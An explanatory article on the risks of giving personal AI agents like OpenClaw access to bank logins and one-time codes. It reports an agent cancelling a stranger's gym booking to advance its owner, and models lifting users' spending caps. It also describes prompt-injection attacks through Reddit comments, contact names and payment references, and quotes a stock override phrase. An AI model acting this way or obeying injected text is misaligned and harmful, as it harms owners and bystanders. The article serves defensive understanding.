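# Security risks of giving a personal AI agent access to bank accounts and two-factor codes

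## What a personal AI agent can read and do with an account

A personal AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks for one person through that person's accounts and devices. For example, it can log in to a booking site and reserve a restaurant table, rather than only suggesting a restaurant as a chatbot would. To do such tasks, it needs access to the person's data and accounts. Read access lets it see data, such as messages or a bank balance, and write access lets it change something, for instance by sending a message or moving money. Some owners have given their agents both kinds of access to their bank accounts, and have also let them read the text messages in which banks send one-time codes (short numbers, valid once or for a few minutes, that confirm a login or a payment).

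Much of the public argument about this concerns OpenClaw, free open-source software by the developer Peter Steinberger, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, dates its first code to 25 November 2025; by mid-February 2026 it had 196,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the owner picks an existing language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and the software lets that model run commands and handle files. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes a background process that runs at intervals to read files, browse the web and send email while the owner sleeps.

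### The agent loop

OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* divides a run into stages. The software takes in a message, assembles the text the model needs, sends that text to the model, runs any tool the model picks, and saves the result. A tool is a function such as opening a web page, clicking a button or reading a file. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model produces either a reply or a structured request to run a particular tool with particular settings, and that the surrounding program intercepts the request and carries it out.

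The result returns to the model as more text, and the model chooses again. If the owner asks whether the rent has gone out, the model might request the bank's web page, receive its text, request a click on the list of transactions, receive the list, and then answer. The owner sets the goal, and the software chooses the steps. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, points out that OpenClaw, unlike a normal app, decides on its own when to use its add-ons and in what order, so a small error in permissions can grow into a large one. By default, a single run can last up to 48 hours before the program stops it.

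Everything the agent reads goes into its context. OpenClaw's *Context* defines this as everything the software sends to the model, including the developers' rules, the conversation so far, tool output, and the contents of files and attachments. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the context as a single stream of text, which labels divide into roles such as "user" and "tool". These labels don't always separate the user's words from other text. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, one message type carries both tool output and anything the user types while the agent is working. OpenClaw also quotes certain fragments and labels them as data rather than instructions, but those labels are themselves text in the stream.

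Engineers have mostly removed a similar weakness from older computer systems. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models to the telephone network before the 1980s, when control signals traveled on the same line as the voice and a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Engineers fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, but no equivalent exists for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database can keep data and commands strictly apart, whereas a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text before it. A bill, a web page and the owner's request therefore reach the model in the same form.

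### What one owner granted

Brandon Wang's *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*, from February 2026, describes what he let his agent do. It could read his text messages, including two-factor codes, and log in to his bank. It also had access to his calendar, the calendar he shares with his partner, his contacts, his reminders, and his workspace in the note-taking service Notion. It could browse the web and act on the sites it visited.

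He also limited the agent's access. It had no access to his email, though mainly because he already liked his email software. He kept it off social networks, which he thought carried risk and no benefit, and gave it only some of his logins. It needed his approval to send a text message. He ran it on a separate machine, restricted the sites it visited and gave it a starting web address for each browsing task.

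In return, he mostly wanted help with routine chores. Every 15 minutes the agent checked new texts for promises and appointments and added them to his calendar. Each evening it summarized the next day's meetings. It monitored more than 30 prices, tracked parcels, kept an inventory of the freezer from photographs, summarized busy group chats, filled out forms and booked the dentist. It also logged in to the restaurant sites Resy and OpenTable with the login codes it found in his texts.

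None of this requires access to a bank account. Wang wrote that the agent could in theory drain his, but his post describes no banking tasks, though he may have left some out. In the Hacker News thread *A sane but bull case on Clawdbot / OpenClaw*, one commenter thought access to a main bank account was a high risk for a fairly low return. Another said bank access was the main attraction, since an agent could collect personal finance deals. Wang explained that each new permission unlocked something useful, and that the value grew faster than his caution. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, made much the same observation to Goldman, as a warning that more access makes these systems both more interesting and more dangerous.

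### Five ways to the money

"Access to a bank account" can mean several different arrangements. The table shows what an agent can usually read and do under each, though details vary by bank and product.

| Connection | What the agent can read | What it can change | What the bank can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's password, entered in a browser | Whatever the owner sees after logging in | Whatever the website allows the owner to do, subject to any further code | A correct login, apparently by the owner |
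| A browser already logged in | The same, plus any other site open in that browser | The same | More activity in a session that the owner began |
| A read-only data connection | The balances and transactions that the connection covers | Nothing at the bank | A data company is reading the account |
| A stored card | The card details, or just the shop's checkout page | Purchases, up to the card's limit | The card, the shop and the amount |
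| A payment service built for agents | What the service releases for the purchase | Payments within limits set in advance | Possibly that an agent is paying, and which one |

A credential is anything that proves to a service who is acting, such as a password, code, login cookie or token. OpenClaw's *Browser login* recommends that owners sign in by hand. It allows the agent to fill in credentials for a task the owner has authorized, though an earlier version told owners not to give the model their credentials. It also warns that automated logins often trigger a website's defenses against bots and can lock the account. Wang makes this less likely by keeping the machine at home and having it use an ordinary Chrome window, so that sites do not raise alerts about a new internet address. The bank would see the right password, the customer's home connection and a common browser, and would have little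 reason to suspect that anyone but the customer was logging in.

Some password managers keep the password away from the model. 1Password offers a version for Anthropic's Claude in which the owner approves each login and the password manager fills in the password and one-time code while Claude isn't reading the page. This is safer than Wang's arrangement, which used Chrome's built-in password manager. He conceded that the agent could let Chrome fill in a password and then read it off the page. But 1Password's approach protects only the password and code. Once logged in, the agent can do as much with the account as before, including sending a payment to the wrong person.

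If a browser is already logged in to a bank, an agent using it needs no password, because the browser holds a login cookie that the bank accepts instead. By default, OpenClaw uses a separate browser profile with none of the owner's sessions in it. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* describes two ways to use the owner's real Chrome instead. In one, Chrome asks for permission when the agent first attaches, so somebody has to be at the computer. The other uses a browser extension and shows no such prompt, so the owner can give orders by phone with nobody at the computer. Access to the owner's Chrome can expose more than a bank password does, since the same browser may also be logged in to email and shops. Many banks end idle sessions after some minutes, which reduces the exposure.

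A read-only data connection usually works through an access token, a credential issued to a program, which the owner can limit in scope and revoke without changing the password. Truthifi, a company that sells such a connection, lets OpenClaw answer questions about balances at Chase and Bank of America. The owner can cut the link in the bank's settings or at Truthifi, and can look up what the agent requested and when. The agent cannot move money this way. But Krebs on Security (2019) reported that criminals who got into accounts through data services used the balances to choose whom to attack next. In the same report, an executive at the data company Yodlee said that many banks accepted a connection from Yodlee's internet address in place of a second authentication factor (proof of identity besides the password).

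Cards are a cruder form of access, but their spending is easier to cap. Scientific American interviewed an OpenClaw user who planned to give his agent a preloaded card with a $100 limit. If the agent had no other way to pay, it could waste or lose at most $100. With an ordinary credit card saved at a large shop, it could spend up to the credit limit, and the bank would have trouble telling the agent's order from the owner's.

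A payment service built for agents would give the agent its own identity and credential. One commenter on Hacker News described a design in which the agent queues payments, the owner approves them with a face scan, and the service issues a short-lived token for a single payment. Of the five arrangements, only this one could let a bank distinguish the agent from the owner, if the service passes the agent's identity on to the bank.

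What an agent can do with an account depends as much on its own software as on how it connects to the bank. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, by the security company Trend Micro, compared two agents and found that ChatGPT Agent typically asked for confirmation before actions with serious consequences and blocked bank transfers. OpenClaw did not require approval once the owner had set its permissions, so it could do much more with the same bank password.

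### How two permissions combine

Suppose the owner tells the agent to pay the electricity bill. The agent searches the owner's text messages and finds one with an amount and the supplier's account number. It opens the bank's website and enters a payment to a payee the owner has never paid before. The bank sends a one-time code to the owner's phone. The agent reads the code in the same inbox where it found the bill and types it in, and the payment goes through.

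Without write access to payments, the agent could only report that a bill was due, and a forged bill would cost the owner nothing until they acted on it. Without read access to messages, the agent would have to ask the owner for the bill's details and could not get the texted code itself. The owner would have to check the phone for the code and would have a chance to notice a strange payee. An agent with both permissions can read an incoming text and complete a payment without anyone reviewing any step. Military Consumer, a US government website, compares the password to a doorknob lock and the texted code to a deadbolt, and notes that a thief needs both keys, which Wang's agent had.

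Wang's restaurant bookings show that an agent can use login codes in practice, at least for reservations. They also show why it is hard to limit which messages the agent can read. For calendar work, the agent skipped any conversation Wang had not answered, which kept out most messages from strangers. But login codes also arrive in unanswered conversations, so an agent that enters them has to read those too.

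### Three routes to loss

Wang compared the risks of his agent with those of a human assistant. For the agent, he listed injected instructions, his own configuration errors, the model's hallucinations, and the general unpredictability of new technology. Money can be lost to these risks in three ways, which differ in who is acting and for whom.

An outsider can redirect the agent through prompt injection, which means writing text that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. The outsider doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent already has access to the account. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools, so the permissions the owner has granted are a fair guide to the possible damage.

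A thief can also steal the credentials that an agent must store to work unattended, and use them without the agent. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model*, OpenClaw stores the key that connects it to its model provider in its configuration files, and exposure of that key is a critical risk. That key does not give access to a bank account, but a browser on the same machine may hold login cookies that do.

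The agent can also do harm without being attacked. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that was managing its owner's place on a gym waiting list. The agent had found that the booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation, and it tried canceling the one held by the first person on the list. It reported that the cancellation had worked and that its owner had moved from fourth place to third. A similarly improper transfer would look to the bank like an ordinary instruction from its customer.

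## How one-time codes protect an account, and what an agent's access to them changes

After someone enters the right password, the bank texts a code to the customer's phone to check that the person logging in also has that phone. The password is something the customer knows and the phone is something the customer has, so they count as two authentication factors. An agent like Wang's, which can log in to the bank and read the texts, can supply both the password and the code.

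### How a service makes and checks a code

When a bank texts a code, its server generates a random number, stores a copy for a few minutes and sends the number to the phone on file. The customer types it into the login page, and the server compares it with the copy. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for government systems, require codes to have at least six digits, expire within ten minutes and work only once. The guidelines do not bind banks, but they give reasons for most of their requirements.

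Guessing such a code rarely works. A six-digit code has a million possible combinations, and NIST caps consecutive wrong attempts at 100, so a guesser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which governs how banks in the EU authenticate their customers, allows five wrong attempts before a block, which lowers the chance to 1 in 200,000. Thieves therefore try to get the code from a person or device that has received it.

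An emailed code works the same way, except that entering it correctly shows only that someone can open the mailbox, which often takes just another password. NIST forbids email as a second factor for this reason and because outsiders may intercept or reroute messages. It still accepts texted codes, but an organization that uses them must offer an alternative, warn its users about the risk and plan for when texts are no longer acceptable. NIST does allow emailed codes for confirming an address and for account recovery (restoring access when someone loses a password). The recovery exception matters because an agent that can read the mailbox can also read those codes.

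An authenticator app receives no message at login. During setup, the server and the app store the same secret key, usually because the customer scans a square barcode with the phone. Afterwards each computes the code separately from the key and the time. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, set out the standard method:

T = ⌊(current Unix time − T₀) / X⌋

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

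Unix time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, T₀ is normally zero, X is 30 seconds, and the brackets mean rounding down. T counts the 30-second intervals that have passed, so it is 1 at 59 seconds and 2 at 60 seconds. HMAC-SHA-1 is a keyed hash, which mixes the secret key K with T and returns 20 bytes that nobody can predict without the key.

"Truncate" turns those 20 bytes into a code short enough to type. The last half-byte gives a position between 0 and 15. The program takes four bytes starting there, drops the first bit, reads the rest as a whole number and keeps its last six digits. If the number is 1,284,755,224, the code is 755224.

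The server does the same calculation and compares the results. Since typing takes time and clocks drift, M'Raihi and colleagues let the server also check codes from earlier intervals. A server that accepts two earlier intervals tolerates a gap of up to about 89 seconds. Once it has accepted a code, it must refuse that code if it is submitted again.

An agent with access to its owner's messages can read texted codes, but not codes from an authenticator app that runs only on the phone, provided the agent cannot see the phone's screen. However, anyone who copies the app's secret key can compute every later code, while reading one text reveals only one code. The setup barcode contains that key, so saving a screenshot of it in a folder the agent can open lets the agent generate codes until the owner sets up a new key.

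### App approvals and passkeys

Some banks send a request to their own app instead of a code, and the customer taps to approve it. An agent that only reads messages cannot approve these requests. The weakness of this method is that people approve requests they did not start. Attackers have sent people repeated requests until someone approved one to make them stop, so NIST no longer accepts a tap alone. It requires the customer to copy a number from one device to the other, which makes it more likely that the customer is taking part in the login. Agents could make this problem worse, because an owner whose agent logs in several times a day would get used to approving logins they did not start and could easily approve an attacker's.

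A passkey replaces the code with a cryptographic signature. The owner's device holds a private key, and the service holds the matching public key. At login, the service sends a random challenge, the device signs it after the owner gives a fingerprint or PIN, and the service checks the signature. The key works only for the real site's domain name, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. NIST counts this method as resistant to phishing (tricking someone into giving credentials to an impostor). It does not count any method in which a person types a code, because a fake site can pass the code on to the real one.

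A passkey's protection against an agent depends on where the key is stored. Some passkeys sync between devices, and if one of those devices is the agent's machine and the key unlocks without the owner, the agent can log in as easily as with a password. A separate hardware key that someone has to touch at each login keeps a person involved.

| Method | What the right response shows | Can an agent that reads messages use it alone? | Does it stop a fake website? |
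|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | Someone can read texts to the customer's number | Yes | No |
| Emailed code | Someone can open the mailbox | Yes, if it reads email | No |
| Authenticator app code | Someone has the app or a copy of its key | Only if it can also reach the app or the key | No |
| Approval in the bank's app | Someone tapped on the registered phone | Only if it can also control the phone | Not by itself |
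| Passkey | A device with the key signed for the real site | Only if it can also unlock the key | Yes |

### What a second factor adds, and how one agent removes it

Suppose that over a year a thief has a 1% chance of getting a customer's password and a 1% chance of getting control of the customer's phone. If the two are independent, meaning that success with one doesn't make success with the other more likely, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. An account that requires both is therefore a hundred times less likely to be broken into than one protected by a password alone.

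If one agent holds the password and reads the texts, anyone who takes control of it has both factors, so a 1% chance of compromising the agent is a 1% chance of losing both. A thief can still try the password and phone separately, which brings the total to about 1.01%. Even if the agent's chance of compromise were only 0.01%, a hundred times lower than that of the password or the phone, it would still about double the original risk.

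These percentages are only illustrative, and assuming independence makes the two-factor login look safer than it is, because many people save their bank password on the same phone that receives the codes. The chance of losing both factors is the chance of losing the password multiplied by the chance of losing the code once the password is lost. If that second chance is 10% instead of 1%, the risk without an agent is 0.1%, and adding the agent multiplies it by about eleven instead of about a hundred.

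Phishing is the main reason to doubt that the two factors are independent, because one deception can capture both. A customer enters a password on a fake bank page, and the thief's software passes it to the real bank. The bank texts the customer a code, which the customer also enters on the fake page. The thief uses the code once, within seconds, so neither a ten-minute expiry nor a single-use rule prevents the login.

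Criminals can also get codes without asking the customer for anything. In SIM swapping, a thief persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to the thief's SIM card, so the thief receives the bank's texts. NIST advises services to look for signs such as a changed SIM or a transferred number before texting a code. Malicious software on a computer or phone can record what the owner types, intercept codes or copy the key from an authenticator app.

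Giving an agent access to one-time codes creates another way to steal them and prevents few of the existing ones. The agent might help a little against phishing if it always starts from the bank's real address, as Wang arranged for each of his agent's browsing tasks, instead of following a link in a message. But text on a web page can also redirect an agent, and researchers have used such text to steal a one-time code through an AI browser.

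### What NIST and the EU require

EU rules require banks to use at least two factors from different categories: knowledge, possession and inherence (a physical trait such as a fingerprint). The law firm A&O Shearman's bulletin *EU Legislation on Strong Customer Authentication Published* (2018) gives the underlying directive's definition of knowledge as something "only the user knows". Read literally, that definition no longer covers a password that the owner has given to an agent.

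The European Commission also requires banks to design the factors so that a breach of one does not make the others unreliable. If a general-purpose device, such as a phone or computer, handles a factor or the code, the bank must reduce the risk from a compromise of that device. The required measures include separate secure software environments and checks for tampering. These duties fall on the bank, but a customer who lets one agent use the password and read the texts removes the separation between the factors. The bank has no control over this and may have no way of noticing it.

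NIST addresses this situation more directly, though it did not write the rule with agents in mind. It accepts a code that arrives on the same device the customer is using to log in, provided that the device does not pass information between the two channels "without the claimant's participation" (the claimant is the person logging in). When an agent on a laptop reads a synced text and types the code into the browser, the laptop passes information between the channels without the customer's participation.

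Sharing a phone is not always a problem, however. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a web edition of the same rules, tells public services to let several people register the same device, such as a family phone that receives everyone's codes. An agent with Wang's permissions has both the code and the password, whereas a relative who sees a code on the family phone usually lacks the matching password.

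For online payments, the EU also requires dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Suppose a customer approves a payment of €80 to the electricity supplier, and malware then replaces the supplier's account number with a thief's. The bank should refuse the payment because the code is valid only for a payment to the supplier.

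Dynamic linking gives much less protection when an agent accepts a forged bill. The agent enters the thief's account number from the start, so the bank generates a code for that account, and the payment's amount and payee match the code. If the bank's text names the payee, the owner might notice that it isn't the usual supplier, but the agent would probably compare the text with the forged bill and find that they agree.

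Nor does every payment need a code. The European Commission lets banks skip the second factor in several situations, including:

- payments to someone on the customer's list of trusted payees
- later payments in a regular series, if the amount and the payee stay the same
- transfers between the customer's own accounts at one bank
- remote payments of up to €30, until a limit on either the total (€100) or the number of payments (five) since the last check requires a new one
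- larger payments that the bank's fraud analysis rates as low risk, up to a threshold

An agent in a logged-in session could make such payments without reading any messages. Adding a trusted payee requires the second factor, but only once, so an agent that can read codes could add a payee today and pay it next month without a code. The regulation limits inactivity after login to five minutes, but this has little effect on an agent that stays active.

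### Whether the code still shows that the customer agreed

A bank that receives the right code usually takes it as a sign that its customer wanted the login or payment. NIST calls the underlying idea authentication intent, and says a login demonstrates it if the customer has to respond explicitly to each request, for example by typing in a one-time code. This is meant to make it harder for software, such as malware, to use someone's credentials without their knowledge. When an agent types the code, the bank still gets an explicit response, but it comes from software and doesn't by itself show that the customer intended the request.

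NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the customer is present, because the token may remain valid long after the customer has left. The same caution makes sense for one-time codes that an agent can read at any hour.

The owner may still have agreed to the payment. Someone who tells an agent to pay this month's €80 electricity bill, and whose agent pays exactly that, has agreed in much the same way as someone who reads a code aloud to their spouse. It is harder to say that an owner agreed if they told the agent to keep the bills paid and let it decide what counted as a bill. That owner agreed to let the agent pay bills but never considered this payee or amount. Under dynamic linking, the bank should have made the payer aware of both. If only the agent read the text, the payer knew neither, even though the bank sent the right information.

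The bank receives the same code whether the owner typed it, the agent typed it on a clear instruction, or the agent typed it after text from a stranger had redirected the agent. The bank could tell these cases apart from the owner's instructions and the agent's log, but it normally has neither. A code that an agent can read is therefore weak evidence that the owner agreed to a particular payment.

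### From a mailbox to a bank login

An agent that can reset the bank password may not need to know it. For an account with two-factor login, one recovery method NIST accepts is a recovery code plus one factor the customer still has. The recovery code may arrive by email and the remaining factor may be a code sent by text, so someone who can read the customer's email and texts can pass both checks. An emailed recovery code may stay valid for 24 hours, compared with ten minutes for a texted one.

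At a bank that relies on email and texts for recovery, an attacker who controls an agent with access to both could proceed as follows:

1. The agent searches the mailbox for messages from banks, which show where the owner has an account and perhaps the username.
2. It reports a forgotten password on the bank's website and opens the reset link that the bank emails.
3. It reads the code that the bank texts, enters it and chooses a new password.
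4. It logs in, enters a payment and confirms it with another texted code.

Many banks ask for more than this, such as a card number, a date of birth or a fresh identity check. The mailbox may also contain some of these details, in old statements or scanned forms. A code sent by post or an in-person identity check would stop the attack.

Access to someone's email and texts can matter more than their bank password, because a thief with that access can reset the password and read the codes, while a thief with only the password can't get past the first texted code. For the same reason, changing the bank password doesn't help much while the agent can still read the messages.

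Access to texts alone may be enough to get into the bank account if the email provider also accepts a texted code for recovery, because that code gives access to the mailbox, which helps in getting into the bank account. Wang kept his agent out of his email, which would block step 2, but he let it read his texts, so his protection would depend partly on how his email provider handles a lost password. Recovery codes that a service issues in advance are another weak point. NIST intends people to keep them offline, for instance on paper, but if someone saves a copy in a notes app, any agent that can read the notes can read the codes.

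### The Meta support chatbot

In spring 2026, attackers used a support chatbot run by Instagram's owner, Meta, to take over Instagram accounts through the recovery procedure. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video the attackers had posted, in which the attacker connected through an internet address near the victim's home town, asked for a password reset and chose to chat with Meta's AI assistant. The attacker then told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which allowed the attacker to reset the password. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant.

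Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, blames a bug outside the AI tool. Meta says that the system sent a password-reset link to the email address the requester gave without checking that it was the one on the account, and that the tool itself "worked properly". It made little difference to the victims which component should have done the check. Ian Goldin, a researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that criminals can trick chatbots into giving access to an account just as they trick human support staff.

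Gizmodo's *Meta says thousands of Instagram accounts were breached* cites a filing in Maine that dates the breach from 17 April to its discovery on 31 May. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reports the filing's total of 20,225 people, which is probably too high because some of them may have reset their own passwords. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that takeovers continued for a day after Meta said the problem was solved.

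Meta's system issued a new link or code and sent it straight to the attackers, who never needed to see anyone's inbox. Some accounts of the case get this wrong. *Cyber Insecurity in the Age of AI Agents*, an anonymous blog post on voidst.one, described attackers who prompted the chatbot to "forward password reset codes", which suggests that it passed on messages meant for the victims.

Meta wrote that the attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication, and the attackers said that their method failed on accounts that had it. According to Krebs on Security, even a texted code, the weakest kind that Instagram offers, would probably have stopped them. The attackers had a new password but could not read the victim's texts. An attacker who also controlled the victim's personal agent, with access to those texts, could have read the code and logged in.

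### Hiding the bank's alerts

Alerts are often the account owner's last chance to notice a theft. NIST requires a service to notify the owner after an account recovery or when someone registers a new factor. The service must support at least two notification addresses, mainly in case one goes out of date, and must send each notice to every address on file except postal ones. An owner who has registered two addresses may still see a warning when a thief controls one inbox. The second address adds little protection if the two are the owner's email and phone number and one agent manages both inboxes.

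An agent under an attacker's control that has write access to the mailbox can delete the bank's warning or move it to a folder the owner never opens. It can also create a filter that does this to every later message from the bank and keeps working after the owner disconnects the agent. On a phone or a computer with synced texts, it may be able to delete the texted alert too. Some banks ask customers to reply yes or no to a text about a suspicious payment, and an agent with permission to send texts could answer yes. Wang's agent needed his approval before it sent a text, so he would have a chance to stop that reply.

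Read access alone can have a similar effect if the owner has stopped reading their messages. Someone who relies on a daily summary will miss any alert it leaves out, even though the alert is still in the inbox. A notice in the bank's app or a letter by post does not depend on either inbox. NIST requires a letter after an account recovery if the only other address for notices is the one that received the recovery code.

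## How outside text can redirect the agent

A personal agent reads a lot of text that its owner did not write, including emails, web pages, payment references and contact names. Anyone who can put text there can try to give the agent orders. David C describes a recruiter who asks a language model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. If the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the CV in its text, the model may follow it, even though the recruiter only asked for an assessment.

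This attack is called prompt injection. Willison (2025) says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term and that people often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a chatbot into producing something its maker forbids. Jailbreaking a chatbot to get a napalm recipe mostly embarrasses the chatbot's maker, while prompt injection can harm an agent's owner by getting the agent to follow a stranger's orders.

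### Why filters do not solve the problem

Language models are useful because they follow instructions in plain language. But Willison points out that they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source, because everything reaches them in one stream of text.

Developers can make an attack less likely to work by training the model to give priority to its owner, marking outside text as data, or running a detector over the text before the model reads it. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special permissions that an outsider can trick into acting on the outsider's behalf. He doubts that programmers can ever fully fix this weakness in a language model, though they can usually fix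 it in ordinary software.

Filters for suspicious phrases are weaker still. A filter can block a stock phrase such as "ignore your previous instructions," but an attacker can word the same order in countless other ways. Researchers at the security company Blue41 got past the filters on a bank's AI assistant with an instruction that looked like an ordinary payment description when read alone.

Some companies claim that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. Suppose an attacker sends 20 differently worded emails, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones. But an attacker who can buy the same filter can test wordings in advance. The model may still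 not follow an instruction that gets through, but its responses vary, so the same text can fail once and work later.

### Willison's three conditions

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An agent with access to an inbox, a bank account and a web browser meets each of these conditions in more than one way.

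| Access | Private data | Text from outsiders | Ways to send something out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | One-time codes, statements, reset links | Any incoming message | Sending or forwarding a message |
| Bank account | Balances and past payments | Payment references and payers' names | A payment, including its reference |
| Web browser | Any site where the owner is logged in | Pages, comments and advertisements | Forms, posts and web addresses |

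An agent can leak a two-factor code through a web address, which is easy to overlook. If the agent opens a page on an attacker's site and the address ends in the six-digit code, the attacker can read the code in the site's log. This works even if the agent is not allowed to send email or post comments.

Removing any one of the conditions blocks this kind of theft. When researchers reported such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and other products, the companies usually responded by closing the route the data left by. That can work for a product whose maker controls all its tools. But when an owner connects an agent to one company's mailbox, a bank and a browser, no single company controls the combination, so the owner has to notice the problem.

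Wang's agent met all three conditions. It could read his codes, receive text from anyone with his phone number, and fill in forms on websites. But his approval rule for outgoing texts closed one route for sending data out, and his limits on which sites it visited reduced both the outside text it read and the places it could send data.

Willison's conditions describe data theft, but stealing money can require fewer. An agent that reads outsiders' text and can make payments may send money to an attacker without revealing anything private. If the bank requires a code, an agent that can read the code can enter it itself, so the attacker never needs to see it.

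### How a web comment obtained a one-time code

In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave published an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user asked only for a summary of a Reddit page, and Comet obtained a one-time code from the user's mailbox and posted it on Reddit. Brave had a commercial interest in the result because it was developing a competing AI browser agent, but it reported the flaw to Perplexity before publishing the steps in detail.

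The attacker left a Reddit comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the page and clicked Comet's button to summarize it. The agent did everything after that without further input from the user.

| Step | Permission it used | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Comet read the page, including the hidden comment, and followed the instructions | Reading the current page | Marking the page as untrusted, though only some of the time |
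| It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address | Opening other pages as the logged-in user | A summary mode that cannot leave the current page |
| It started a new login to Perplexity, which emailed the user a code | Submitting forms | A check of each action against the user's request, or a question to the user before any login |
| It opened Gmail and read the code | Reading a mailbox where the user was logged in | No access to the mailbox, or a code that does not arrive by email |
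| It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code | Posting in the user's name | Asking the user before posting |
| The attacker read the reply and could log in as the user | None | A second factor that the agent could not read |

Under the same-origin policy, browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading the user's data on another, so a Reddit comment cannot ordinarily open someone's Gmail. The policy did not help here because Comet opened Gmail itself. It moved from site to site as the user would, with access to every account where the user was logged in.

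Limiting Comet to the page it was summarizing would have been the simplest protection, since a summary doesn't require email. Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping powers like access to email out of ordinary browsing. This separation would not help an owner who asks an agent to pay the month's bills, because the agent may need both the mailbox and the bank. Having the agent ask the owner before it logs in or posts is more useful for such a task, provided the owner reads the question before approving.

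They also recommend keeping the user's instructions separate from the page's text when the browser sends them to the model. But they warn that the browser should still treat anything the model produces after reading both as potentially unsafe, so they also propose a separate check of each action. Opening Gmail has no obvious connection to summarizing a Reddit page, so a check could have blocked it even if the model had already accepted the attacker's instructions.

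The demonstration took over a Perplexity account, which required only an email address and an emailed code. At a bank that also requires a password, the attacker would also have needed the password, perhaps from an earlier data leak. The attacker also had to find the reply before the code expired, and the user might have noticed a strange post under their name. Neither difficulty would arise if the agent itself could log in to the bank.

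Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity had an initial fix in place two days later. Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. The flaw appeared to be closed on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added a note saying that further testing showed Perplexity still had not fully prevented this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again.

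According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, the researchers' later disclosures showed that the problem was not specific to Comet, and OpenAI adopted several of their recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

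Agents can also use emailed codes to remove limits their owners have set. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports on tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten leading models bypassed the user's rules and lifted spending caps when they could read one-time codes in the user's email. A spending cap that an agent can raise with a code from the inbox gives much less protection than one that only the owner can change.

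### Commands in a contact's name or a payment reference

A stranger's text can reach an agent through less obvious places than a web comment, such as a contact card. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes an attack on OpenClaw through a contact shared on WhatsApp. The attacker sends the victim a contact with a very long name and a reason to pass it to their agent, such as looking up the person's business. The phone shows only the beginning of the name, and the rest contains an instruction for the agent.

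OpenClaw included a contact's name and phone number in the text it sent to the model, with angle brackets marking where the contact began and ended. But a name can itself contain angle brackets, so an attacker could make the contact appear to end early and make the text after that point look like part of the owner's message. In Imperva's test, the agent downloaded a program from the researchers' server and ran it. The program only created an empty file, but a real attacker could have used the same access to look for stored passwords and login cookies.

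The researchers had first tried hiding a similar instruction in an image, but the model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not follow it. They think developers had trained the model to resist hidden text in images because many people had already reported that attack. The model did follow the instructions in the contact and in the label on a shared map location. Training can therefore help against familiar attacks but fail to protect against a similar instruction in a less familiar place.

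OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23, which passes contact names and location labels to the model separately and marks them as untrusted. The model is now less likely to mistake a name for part of the owner's message, but it could still follow an instruction in a field marked as untrusted. Imperva saw similar weaknesses in other assistants.

A payment reference is a more direct way into a bank customer's data, because anyone who knows an account number can usually send a small payment with a message attached. Blue41 demonstrated this in 2026 on a bank's own AI assistant by sending a customer one or two cents (its post gives both amounts) with an instruction in the description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again.

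The fake request appeared inside the bank's app and could mention the customer's real transactions, so it would have been more convincing than most phishing emails. The attack relied on the customer to hand over the credentials, so the assistant did not need permission to move money. Blue41 and the bank discussed several changes, including limits on links and on which transaction fields reach the model, and then confirmed that the bank's fix worked.

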